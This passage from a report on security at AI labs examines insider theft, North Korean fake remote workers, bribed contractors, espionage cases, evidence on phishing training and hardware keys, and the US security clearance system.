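Britain allows reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was paying some staff to stay out of work for up to a year before joining a rival. Algorithms improve so quickly that secrets go out of date in that time, but a non-compete doesn't stop staff from talking about them. The researcher also loses a year in a fast-moving subject, and the lab pays a salary for no work.

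### What leaving procedures would have caught

In an exit interview, a manager or investigator asks departing employees what they have kept, reminds them of their obligations and usually gets a signature. Ding's video call was much like an exit interview held a few weeks early, and he lied throughout. xAI says Li disclosed only some of what he had taken. Such an interview will not uncover a determined thief, though a signed false statement can help prosecutors later. It is more useful with careless employees, who may have forgotten about old notes on a home computer and will delete them if asked.

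Cutting off access when an employee gives notice would have stopped Ding's searches on 28 December, but it would not have recovered the files he had copied long before. If a lab does this to everyone, honest employees cannot hand over their work properly, and people who plan to leave have another reason to keep quiet about it. A lab could instead immediately limit a departing employee's access to the projects they are handing over. It should lock the laptop and the network account at the same time, since Ding deleted thousands of files in the hours between the two locks.

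An upload alert once caught Ding sending confidential files to a personal account, but the investigator took Ding's word about whether there were others. A search of Ding's full upload history before the call would have exposed the thefts.

Companies could routinely run the same search on everyone who resigns, covering their whole time at the company. Too many people leave Google for investigators to do this carefully by hand. A lab with 3,000 staff that loses a tenth of them each year would need about six searches a week, and AI tools could do much of the first reading. Employees would have to accept that their employer keeps years of detailed records of their work, and some of what the searches found would be private or innocent.

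Google might have found Ding sooner by checking public information than it did through its logs. The day after he presented in Beijing, the investors' organisation that hosted him published a profile naming him and boasting of his work at Google. Google received the tip almost five weeks later. A lab could search for its employees' names in company registers and investor announcements. However, many people have harmless side businesses, and a lab that searched only Chinese sources would be singling out staff by origin.

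## False applicants and bribed contractors

Searching public records for an employee's name helps only if the name is their own. Since at least 2021, North Korean workers have taken remote programming jobs at American companies under the names of real Americans to earn money for their heavily sanctioned government. Other outsiders pay or pressure someone who already has access.

### How a North Korean worker gets hired

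The worker starts with a stolen identity. Because the name and Social Security number belong to a real person, an ordinary background check returns that person's clean record. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold US citizens' identities to North Koreans, who used them to get work at 40 American companies. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*.

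A false applicant also needs a career history and a face to match. The New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* describes applicants with AI-generated résumés and fake LinkedIn histories who use deepfakes in video interviews. Deepfakes are AI imitations of a person's face or voice. In a March 2025 survey by the careers site Resume Genius, about 17% of hiring managers said they had met candidates who used them in video interviews, according to Fortune (2025). The survey could not count deepfakes that fooled the managers, and some of the suspects may have been honest people with a poor video connection. Even Jason Rebholz, who runs an AI security start-up and has researched deepfakes for years, nearly fell for one, according to ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026).

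After hiring the applicant, the company mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it running so that the worker can control it from abroad. Some helpers install remote-access software, which a security team may spot. Others plug in a keyboard-video-mouse switch, a small device that relays the screen and keystrokes from outside the laptop, so the company's logs show an American home internet connection and what looks like an ordinary keyboard. Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" from her home. According to Fortune, photographs from a 2023 raid show each machine labeled with the employer and the matching stolen identity.

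The salary goes to accounts controlled by the helpers, who send most of it overseas. Some North Korean workers have also copied confidential files and threatened to release them unless the employer paid. In early 2024 one North Korean worker opened files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and stole material that included technical data covered by US arms-export rules. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes the theft.

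Companies cannot rely on poor work to identify these employees. Some do the job badly, but others do it so well that managers have been sorry to dismiss them, according to The Week's *Fake AI job seekers are flooding US companies*.

### The scale of the scheme

In the 2026 case, Kejia Wang received a sentence of nine years and Zhenxing Wang received one of seven years and eight months. Their group used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies between 2021 and October 2024. It earned over $5 million for North Korea and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. The group earned about $50,000 per company, less than many programmers earn in a year, so many of the jobs probably lasted only months.

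Chapman's operation was larger. Prosecutors said it involved more than 300 companies and $17 million, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports that eight American laptop hosts were sentenced within five months. The workers themselves are mostly abroad and out of reach. US agencies estimated in 2022 that a worker could earn up to $300,000 a year and that the workers together brought in hundreds of millions.

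Nisos, a security firm, studied a cell of about 22 operatives. Between late 2024 and September 2025 they sent more than 166,000 applications and received at least 76 job offers, according to Recruiting Headlines' *North Korean Cell Infiltrates U.S. Job Market With 167,000 Fake Applications*. That is roughly one offer for every 2,200 applications, but the cell lost almost nothing when it was rejected and could keep applying. Nisos sells protection against this kind of threat, and one cell may not be typical.

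### How KnowBe4 caught its new engineer

In July 2024, KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other firms' staff to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired an impostor as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI, and had passed four video interviews, a background check and reference checks.

On the evening of 15 July, soon after the new hire received his company laptop, KnowBe4's monitoring software detected malware on it. When the security team asked him about it, he said he had been following a router guide to fix a slow connection. The team tried to get him on a call, but he said he was unavailable and then stopped answering. About 25 minutes after the first alert, they cut the laptop off from the network. KnowBe4 said he had obtained no data, partly because it gives new employees very limited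 access.

This account comes entirely from KnowBe4, which had an interest in describing its response as quick. The case still shows that the hiring checks did little to expose the engineer. He was detected because he loaded malware almost at once, and a worker who wanted only the salary would have raised no alert that night.

Another security firm exposed a suspected North Korean applicant before hiring him. In June 2025, it researched his history in public sources and prepared interview questions to check his account (Underhill, 2026, *New North Korean AI Hiring Scheme Targets US Companies*). An interviewer might ask about a former office or the neighbourhood on the candidate's résumé. Such questions take preparation, though, and an applicant using an AI assistant on the same screen may answer them well.

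### False applicants at AI labs

In a document for its November 2026 share offering, Anthropic told investors that it had faced, and expected to keep facing, "individuals seeking employment under false identities". Constantin reports that Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure staff after they join. Companies list many hypothetical risks in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic said it had already encountered false applicants. It did not say how many there were, where they came from or whether it had hired any.

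OpenAI's threat reports describe ChatGPT accounts used to write false résumés and prepare for interviews in schemes resembling North Korea's. The reports do not cover how many people in such schemes have applied to OpenAI itself.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model, Claude, to pass technical interviews and then do the work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it. North Korea once had to train programmers for years before it could place them abroad, which limited the number of applicants. AI removes much of that limit and makes it harder for an employer to notice that a new hire cannot do the job unaided.

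North Korean hackers have also posed as employers. They imitated a recruitment platform and advertised a product manager's job working on Claude at Anthropic, according to a CNN story in the AI Incident Database. Applicants who expect a coding test are likely to run whatever software the supposed interviewer sends them. An engineer at another lab who took the test on a work laptop could unintentionally give the hackers access to that lab's systems, and might hesitate to report it because that would reveal the job search.

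### The bribes at Coinbase

Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, lost customer data when criminals paid some of its customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customers' records. Coinbase had no reason to doubt these workers' identities. On 11 May 2025 the criminals emailed the company and demanded $20 million to keep the material private.

The breach affected 69,461 customers, according to Coinbase's notice to Maine's attorney general. The criminals obtained names, home addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. They did not get passwords or direct access to anyone's money. They wanted the records so they could call customers, pose as Coinbase and persuade them to hand over their cryptocurrency.

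Coinbase told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that in earlier months its monitoring had caught some of the support workers opening records without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them immediately. It concluded that the incidents belonged to a single campaign only after it received the ransom email. Google made a similar mistake when it resolved one suspicious upload by Linwei Ding without looking for others. When several support workers misuse their access within a few months, a company should ask who might be paying them.

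Some of the copying avoided computer controls. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a worker at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that handled support for Coinbase in India, had been caught photographing her screen with her own phone.

Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same $20 million as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It promised to repay customers the criminals had tricked into sending money, and said it would open a new support centre in the United States. It estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, far more than the criminals can have paid in bribes.

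### The Palantir and Nvidia cases

In November 2026, US prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a Russian national, with secretly working for Moscow and stalking employees of a technology and defence company. The indictment does not name the company, but the description fits Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. According to Maxwell's *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (2026), D'iu has been in federal custody since 2 November. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

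According to the court papers, D'iu's handlers recruited him on Telegram and sent him profiles of employees with their home addresses, relatives, and "strengths and weaknesses". He allegedly knocked on doors dressed as a food-delivery driver to check who lived there. He also photographed employees' laptop screens at cafés near the office and carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from staff nearby. It is unclear from the filings whether the handlers obtained any data. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that he received three cash payments of $15,000.

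D'iu never worked for the company, so no employment check could have found him. The profiles suggest that his handlers wanted to learn which employees they could frighten, bribe or befriend. Employees can make such profiling harder by not opening sensitive work in cafés, but they can do little about a stranger who already has their address.

The other case involves Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026), citing CBS News, reports that the FBI is investigating whether the woman, Alice Huang, broke the law on registering as a foreign agent. Despite its title, the article describes an investigation of her, not the company, and it reports no charges. Jensen Huang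 says he did not know she was a suspected intelligence operative until he read about it in the press. The suspicion rests on press reports about intelligence, which are much weaker evidence than an indictment.

### Checking identity in person

A background check can show that a named person has a clean record, but not that the applicant is that person. American employers must inspect new employees' identity documents, but since 2023 many have been allowed to do it over live video. A lab could require every new hire, including contractors' staff, to collect their laptop in person and show a passport. That would stop most of the North Korean workers described here, because they are abroad and rely on never meeting the employer.

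A better-funded opponent could get past an identity check with forged papers. D'iu's handlers allegedly arranged for him to receive a genuine US passport, stolen from a woman in New York and altered to show his photograph. The FBI intercepted it. Reading the passport's chip, which stores a digitally signed copy of the original photograph, should expose this kind of forgery. A lab also has to check more than once, since a paid stand-in could collect the laptop and take it to a laptop farm.

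Most of the cost of an in-person identity check falls on honest people who live far from an office, but one trip costs little compared with an engineer's salary. Staff who come in every day need no special procedure to prove who they are. Identity is therefore hardest to confirm for remote employees and for suppliers' workers, whom the lab may never meet. In the Justice Department's announcement of several guilty pleas, the FBI asked companies to improve their vetting of remote workers in particular.

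### Limiting what contractors can open

Identity checks would not have helped Coinbase, because the bribed support workers did not need false names. Support workers only need to see the records of customers who have contacted the company. Software can block access to a record unless the customer has an open case, hide identity documents, and alert a supervisor when a worker views far more records than their colleagues. Companies can also keep phones out of the workroom. These limits slow support down, and a bribed worker could still copy the records they legitimately handle, but criminals would get fewer records from each worker and would have to bribe more people to get the same number.

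An AI lab can apply the same idea to the outside workers who label its data. In Anthropic's April 2026 breach, a key limited to one model, one project and one week would have given the contractors much less access. KnowBe4's similar restrictions on new staff limited the damage from an impostor its interviewers had missed.

### Reporting an approach

The most effective defence against a bribe is an employee who reports it. In 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, tried to recruit a worker at a Nevada company to help put malicious software on its network, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware into a Computer Network*. Elon Musk later confirmed that the company was Tesla. Kriuchkov offered the employee up to $1 million over drinks, where no monitoring system could have detected it. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents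 recorded further meetings before arresting Kriuchkov.

The police inquiry into D'iu also began with an employee, who called 911 and drove to a patrol car. He had allegedly followed her nearly 30 miles from the office. Palantir's security footage then showed his rented car outside the office on earlier days and possibly two other attempts to follow staff. A company needs a first report of an odd encounter before it can search its footage for others.

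Employees can have good reasons to keep quiet about a foreign contact. They may have already accepted a dinner or a small consulting fee, have relatives in the country concerned, or fear that the company will treat them as a suspect. A lab can encourage them to report by promising not to punish anyone who does so promptly, even if they handled the first contact badly, and by sending reports to a small team outside the employee's own management. The lab has to keep this promise, because colleagues will notice if the first person to report loses access to their project. Staff also need a way to raise concerns about executives, perhaps directly with the board, since a foreign service has more to gain from befriending a chief executive than a junior engineer.

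Companies would also benefit from warning one another about false applicants, because someone whom one lab turns away can apply to the next with the same face and a different name. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 AI leaders, officials and other experts ranked systems for sharing incidents and threat information second in importance among proposed AI security measures. Vetting staff for access to sensitive AI was also on the list but did not make the top ten. Sharing with the government has been less satisfactory, and some technology executives call its help against foreign spies one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Labs that shared lists of suspect applicants would need to be careful with the names, because many are stolen from real Americans who may one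 day apply for a job themselves.

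## Phishing training tested on thousands of employees

Unlike the Coinbase support workers who took bribes, some employees let an attacker in by mistake, often by responding to a phishing message, which tricks people into handing over a password or opening an infected file. A typical phishing email imitates the IT department, warns that the reader's password is about to expire and links to a fake login page. At an AI lab, one researcher's password could give an attacker access to the documents and chat threads that hold much of the lab's unpublished work.

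Companies usually respond to phishing with training. Many require a yearly online course, and many also send their staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link in one lands on a page explaining the mistake. Researchers call this "embedded training" because the lesson is part of the test. They know more about phishing training than about most other security training because the fake emails let them observe how thousands of people behave at work when they don't know which message is a test.

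### A hospital trial with 19,500 employees

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. During 2023 the centre sent more than 19,500 employees one fake phishing email a month for eight months, chosen from a set of ten. It randomly divided the employees into five groups of nearly 4,000. Those in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups got a lesson, either a page to read or a set of questions to answer. Some lessons gave general advice, and others went through the email that had just fooled the employee.

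On average, trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction of 9.5%. With groups this large, the difference is unlikely to be chance.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to reset an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy, with almost no difference between the control group (31.0%) and the trained groups (30.8%). Training made more difference with one of the least effective emails, about a problem with a login account, which 3.4% of the control group and about 1.1% of the trained groups clicked on.

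By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided seven emails fell for the eighth. Embedded training reaches only people who have just failed a test, so it misses many of those who will fail the next one.

The researchers also looked at the centre's compulsory yearly course. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it eleven months earlier. If the course worked and its effect faded, the first group should have clicked less. This is a weaker test than the experiment, because the centre had no group of employees who never took the course.

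### Who finished the lessons

More than half of the embedded lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees confirmed that they had finished in only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email than those who received one but didn't finish it. A manager might conclude that the lab should make everybody finish.

The comparison does not establish that the interactive lesson reduced clicking, because employees chose whether to finish it. People who answer every question after a mistake are probably more careful than average, and might have clicked less without any lesson. Ho and colleagues give one reason to think the lesson itself helped. If finishing were only a sign of carefulness, employees who finished the reading pages should also have done better later, and they did not. However, the reading pages took much less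 effort to finish. Employees completed the general reading page about twice as often as the general interactive lesson, so finishing the interactive one may have been a stronger sign of carefulness. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to make a random half of its staff complete the lesson.

Mandatory training has not worked well elsewhere. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site that reviewed more than a dozen studies, describes an experiment in which an American healthcare organisation sent 20 fake phishing emails to over 5,400 employees. After the 15th email, it required everyone who had clicked on at least five to take a training course. Those employees still clicked more often than their colleagues afterwards.

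### The ETH Zurich experiments

An earlier trial found that embedded training can do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the trial, which took place at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. From July 2019 to October 2020, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees. A randomly chosen half saw a lesson whenever they did something dangerous, such as typing a password into a fake page. That half did something dangerous 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the half without lessons.

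A questionnaire suggests why. Among respondents who remembered the lesson page, 43% said it made them feel safe and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some of them may have thought a filter had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so these percentages are rough. Employees could choose whether to read the lesson, and the researchers warn that their result might not hold for training delivered in other ways.

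Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to find out which part of embedded training has any effect. They followed 4,554 employees of a Swiss company through three fake phishing emails in 2021. This time the lesson helped. Of the 127 people in the control group who entered login details at least once, ten did so for all three emails, compared with one of the 151 who saw a lesson.

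Other employees got no lesson, only an email the next morning, also sent to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Of the 136 people in that group who fell for at least one phishing email, two fell for all three, so the warning worked about as well as the lesson. The researchers concluded that people benefit from the reminder that phishing exists, and that the content of the lesson adds little. Very few people failed every test, but the conclusion fits the San Diego data, since people learn little from a page in ten seconds. Offering a box of chocolates to people who reported phishing made no measurable difference.

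### A financial firm and a university

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested training given before the fake email. At an American financial technology company, about 6,000 randomly chosen employees watched video lectures and took a quiz, and another 6,000 also did interactive exercises. A control group of 462 received no training until the experiment ended. Each person then received one fake email within three months. The click rate was 9.8% in the control group and 10.5% among the trained employees.

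The paper's title overstates its result. The trial is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. The control group had only 462 people, so its click rate has a margin of error of almost three percentage points in either direction. The company kept the group small because most staff had to take the course that year for compliance reasons.

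In the same trial, the researchers rated each email's difficulty on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, based on its visible errors and how well it fit the recipient's job. Easy emails fooled 7.0% of recipients and hard ones 15.0%. A security team that has promised its board a low click rate can therefore achieve it by sending easier emails. Attackers can easily use a language model to avoid the spelling mistakes and clumsy phrases that give an email away, so a lab should probably plan for the higher figure.

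*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large analysis, covers 17 fake phishing campaigns that a large research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that people learned that clicking had no bad consequences.

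This was not a randomised trial, and everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so we can't tell how the same people would have behaved without one. The lesson's wording also seemed to matter, because the harmful effect largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails.

### Why other studies find that training works

Studies that pool many smaller experiments are much more favourable to training. In *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.75. Here d is the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people, divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

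The average combines a large effect on what people know with a much smaller one on what they do. The effect on knowledge, attitudes and similar measures was 1.02. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 85% of untrained people. The effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, and 33 measured behaviour. Some of those 33 only asked people how they behaved.

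Many favourable results come from people who had agreed to be trained. Schöni et al. (2025), for example, found that personalised training improved participants' scores for knowledge, attitudes and ability to detect phishing. Volunteers have set aside time for a lesson and expect a test, unlike a busy nurse checking email at work. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues discuss, participants spent 15 minutes on training.

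Training also looks more effective when studies have short follow-ups. In a 2020 study described by Cybersecurity Dive, people were still better at spotting fraudulent emails four months after training, but the improvement had disappeared by six months.

Researchers at Tel Aviv University sent three fake emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli institution and concluded that simulated phishing works. Ho and colleagues object that the study did not compare trained staff with a true control group. Since one email can fool fifteen times as many people as another, a fall in the click rate may only mean that the later emails were less convincing.

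Proofpoint, which sells phishing training and supplied the platform for the San Diego trial, accepts that the large randomised studies found almost no effect. It has a strong commercial reason to dispute them, so its agreement carries some weight.

### One email to 2,000 people

Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff and 2% of them click on a particular phishing email. An attacker who sends it to everyone gets 40 clicks. Training that cut clicks by a fifth, roughly the improvement among people who finished interactive lessons in San Diego, would leave 32, and the attacker may need only one. For the lab to have even a 50% chance of no clicks, the click rate would have to fall to about one in 2,900.

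Two per cent is also optimistic. Sommestad and Karlzén's *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* found an average rate of 21% across 48 papers.

Embedded training would reduce clicks by less than a fifth, because so few people would finish the lesson. At San Diego's completion rate, about ten of the 40 people who clicked would finish it. If each of those ten had a one-in-five chance of clicking on the next email, they would click about twice in total, and a 19% improvement would prevent less than half a click.

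A careful attacker might write to only 50 researchers. If each independently has a 2% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 64%. If each has a 1.6% chance, it falls to 55%. That reduction is worth having if it costs little, but an attacker who has studied 50 people will probably write something more convincing than the average phishing email.

A yearly one-hour course for 2,000 employees would take 2,000 hours of staff time, about one person's working year. A lab may still have to run one for its insurers, customers or regulators, but it should keep the course short and not count it as protection for the weights.

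### Employees as an alarm system

An employee who deletes a phishing email protects only their own account, but if they report it, the security team can remove copies from other inboxes and block the fake website. Lain and colleagues tested this in the 15-month experiment by giving staff a button for reporting suspicious emails.

About 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. From these figures the researchers estimated that if phishing emails reached 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would very likely come within five minutes. In the last five months of the experiment, employees' reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and software sorted most of the reported emails, leaving about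 1.5 a day for the IT department to check by hand.

At the financial firm, 17 emails were both clicked and reported. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. An analyst might need most of that time to read the report, confirm it and write a blocking rule, so the company would need software to do some of this automatically. Rozema and Davis found no significant evidence that training made the first report come sooner.

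An AI lab has some advantage in reporting phishing. In the ETH experiment, office workers who used computers all day reported 22% of the fake emails, more than twice the share that other staff did. Yet they fell for the emails about as often as field staff who rarely used a computer, so a lab should not assume that its engineers are immune. The researchers were unsure whether their results would hold at a software company. Reporting is much less useful against an email written for one researcher, because nobody else receives a copy and could report it.

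Employees who have just typed a password into a phishing page have the most urgent information to report. Of those who fell for a fake email and saw no lesson telling them so, only 6% reported it immediately. Some may not have noticed, and others may have feared trouble. CREST's *Phishing your staff* warns that fear of punishment can stop people reporting security incidents. The Swiss company's warning emails, which were copied to the employee's manager, are therefore a doubtful model, even though they reduced repeat failures. A lab would do better to thank people who report their own mistakes within minutes, and its senior staff can set an example by reporting theirs.

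### Warnings and login keys

Technical measures did better than lessons in the same experiments. In the ETH trial, the company added a banner to some of its fake emails, warning that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw a short banner clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group that saw none. A longer banner listing the reasons for suspicion did not help significantly more. The company put banners only on its own fake emails, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where filters also flag innocent messages and people learn to ignore warnings that are often wrong.

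Phishing-resistant login keys make a stolen password much less useful. The usual kind is a small device that an employee plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. When the employee registers it with a website, the device creates a secret linked to that site's exact address. At each login, the real site sends a random number, and the device uses the secret to sign it. A fake site has a different address, so the device has no matching secret and sends nothing the attacker can use. A code from a text message lacks this protection, because an employee can type it into the fake page and the attacker can enter it on the real site within seconds.

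Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that in 2022 attackers sent text messages to at least 76 of its employees, and three typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers still could not get in, because every employee had to use a physical key. The same hackers compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations, according to figures that Rozema and Davis cite. Google said in 2018 that it had confirmed no account takeovers since it began requiring keys for its more than 85,000 staff in early 2017. Both reports come from the companies themselves, and neither had a control group. However, keys do not rely on employees being attentive, so this evidence is more convincing than similar evidence for training would be.

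Ho and colleagues also recommend hardware keys, along with password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. At roughly $50 each, two keys for each of 2,000 employees would cost about $200,000. The lab would also need a safe way to replace lost keys, because an attacker can phone the help desk and pretend to be an employee who has lost one. Keys don't protect against infected files, such as the fake coding tests that North Korean hackers send to job applicants, or against a friendly caller who asks about the last training run.

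### Training and disloyal staff

All these experiments concern people who make mistakes. An employee who plans to steal files already knows it is wrong, and a login key does not protect against someone whose own key opens the account. Google's regular security training did not stop Linwei Ding.

Insider-threat awareness training teaches the honest colleagues of people like Ding to notice and report warning signs, such as unexplained travel or repeated requests for unrelated documents. None of the phishing trials tested this training. It is much harder to test, because a company can send 19,500 fake emails in a month but could hardly stage hundreds of fake insider threats.

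A lab could still run smaller tests. A member of the security team could ask randomly chosen researchers for access to a project unrelated to the team's work, or call them pretending to be a former colleague. The lab could then compare how many trained and untrained people refused, and how many reported the request. The phishing results suggest counting those actions and ignoring quiz scores.

Good results in such a test might not carry over to a real insider case, because reporting a strange email takes one click and harms nobody, while reporting a colleague can damage a friendship or end a career. Colleagues of several American spies noticed something wrong and kept quiet.

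## The US security clearance system

The United States government investigates people before letting them read classified information and keeps checking them while they have access, rather than relying only on colleagues to notice disloyalty. People who pass the investigation receive a security clearance, and several million civil servants, soldiers and contractors hold one. RAND's strictest measures for AI labs draw on this system, so its record is useful for deciding how far a lab should investigate its staff.

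### How a clearance works

Clearances have three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage a leak could do. Some intelligence is also restricted by subject, and people need a further approval, known as SCI access, to see it.

People can apply for a clearance only if an agency or approved contractor sponsors them for a job that requires one. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators, most of them working for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the candidate and people who know them, such as neighbours and former colleagues.

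An official called an adjudicator then judges the file against 13 guidelines. Under the foreign influence guideline, the adjudicator considers whether relatives, friends or property abroad could divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure. The financial guideline covers unpaid debts and unexplained wealth, and the personal conduct guideline covers dishonesty, including lies told during the investigation. Other guidelines cover alcohol, crime and past handling of protected information, among other things.

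A single problem does not necessarily disqualify a candidate. Each guideline also lists facts that count in the candidate's favour, so someone who fell into debt after losing a job and is now repaying it may well pass. Adjudicators call this weighing of good and bad the "whole person" concept.

Most candidates pass the screening. In reports to Congress during the 2010s, most US intelligence agencies said they had refused fewer than one applicant in ten. That figure probably understates the effect of the screening, because some people with serious problems never apply and others withdraw. The screening may also deter people who would have passed. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, calls the fear of losing a clearance over mental health a "pervasive myth". A lab that asked its staff about mental health could raise similar fears, and some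 employees might avoid treatment as a result.

### Continuous vetting and its delays

For decades the government reinvestigated clearance holders only every five or ten years. Someone who went bankrupt a month after a review could keep their access for years before an investigator looked at their finances again. In 2018 the government launched the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform, partly because officials had come to see such infrequent checks as inadequate, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade*.

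The reform replaces periodic reviews with continuous vetting. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for the names of clearance holders and flag anything new. An analyst then confirms that the record belongs to the right person and decides whether it matters. By January 2025 the government had enrolled everyone in national security positions, according to *Federal Workforce*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The government expected to add staff in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets, by October 2025. *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a government progress report, describes plans to extend the checks gradually to the whole vetted workforce.

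The computer system meant to support all this is years late. The Pentagon began building it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* reports that the project still has no reliable schedule. An official told lawmakers that DCSA planned to have its core services, including a new questionnaire, running by the end of the following year, according to DefenseScoop.

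Initial clearances are also slow. Agencies have missed their time targets for nearly every phase of the process, and GAO found that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance kept growing from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. These delays leave jobs unfilled. In September 2026, CISA, the agency that protects US civilian networks, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

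DCSA says that using AI cuts background checks from months to hours. One of its officials said the agency was using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the results to a human (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). Faster checks are not necessarily more accurate, and the agency has an interest in praising its own project. Still, investigators spend much of their time collecting and comparing records, which software does well.

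An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have complained about how DCSA handles its alerts and have asked for data. In September 2026, an inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns. Department officials dispute this, saying it is wrong to suggest that the employees went years without proper vetting (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*).

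### Americans who spied between 1947 and 2015

The best evidence on whom the system missed comes from a database of Americans involved in espionage, kept by a research centre that the Pentagon set up in 1986 after the navy radioman John Walker was found to have spied for two decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 of these people, using press reports, court papers and other open sources. Most were convicted spies, but Herbig also included people who had fled, died or struck a plea bargain if the evidence against them was clear. Her definition of espionage includes leaks to the press, illegal exports and theft of trade secrets for a foreign government.

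Of the 209, 138 (about two-thirds) held a clearance when they began, so they had already passed some form of vetting. Another 62 held no clearance at the time, but 21 of them worked with an accomplice who had access and ten relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs. The clearance status of the remaining nine is unknown.

Herbig also judged each person's strongest motive. The motives included divided loyalties, or putting another country or cause before the United States, and ingratiation, or wanting to please someone.

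| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

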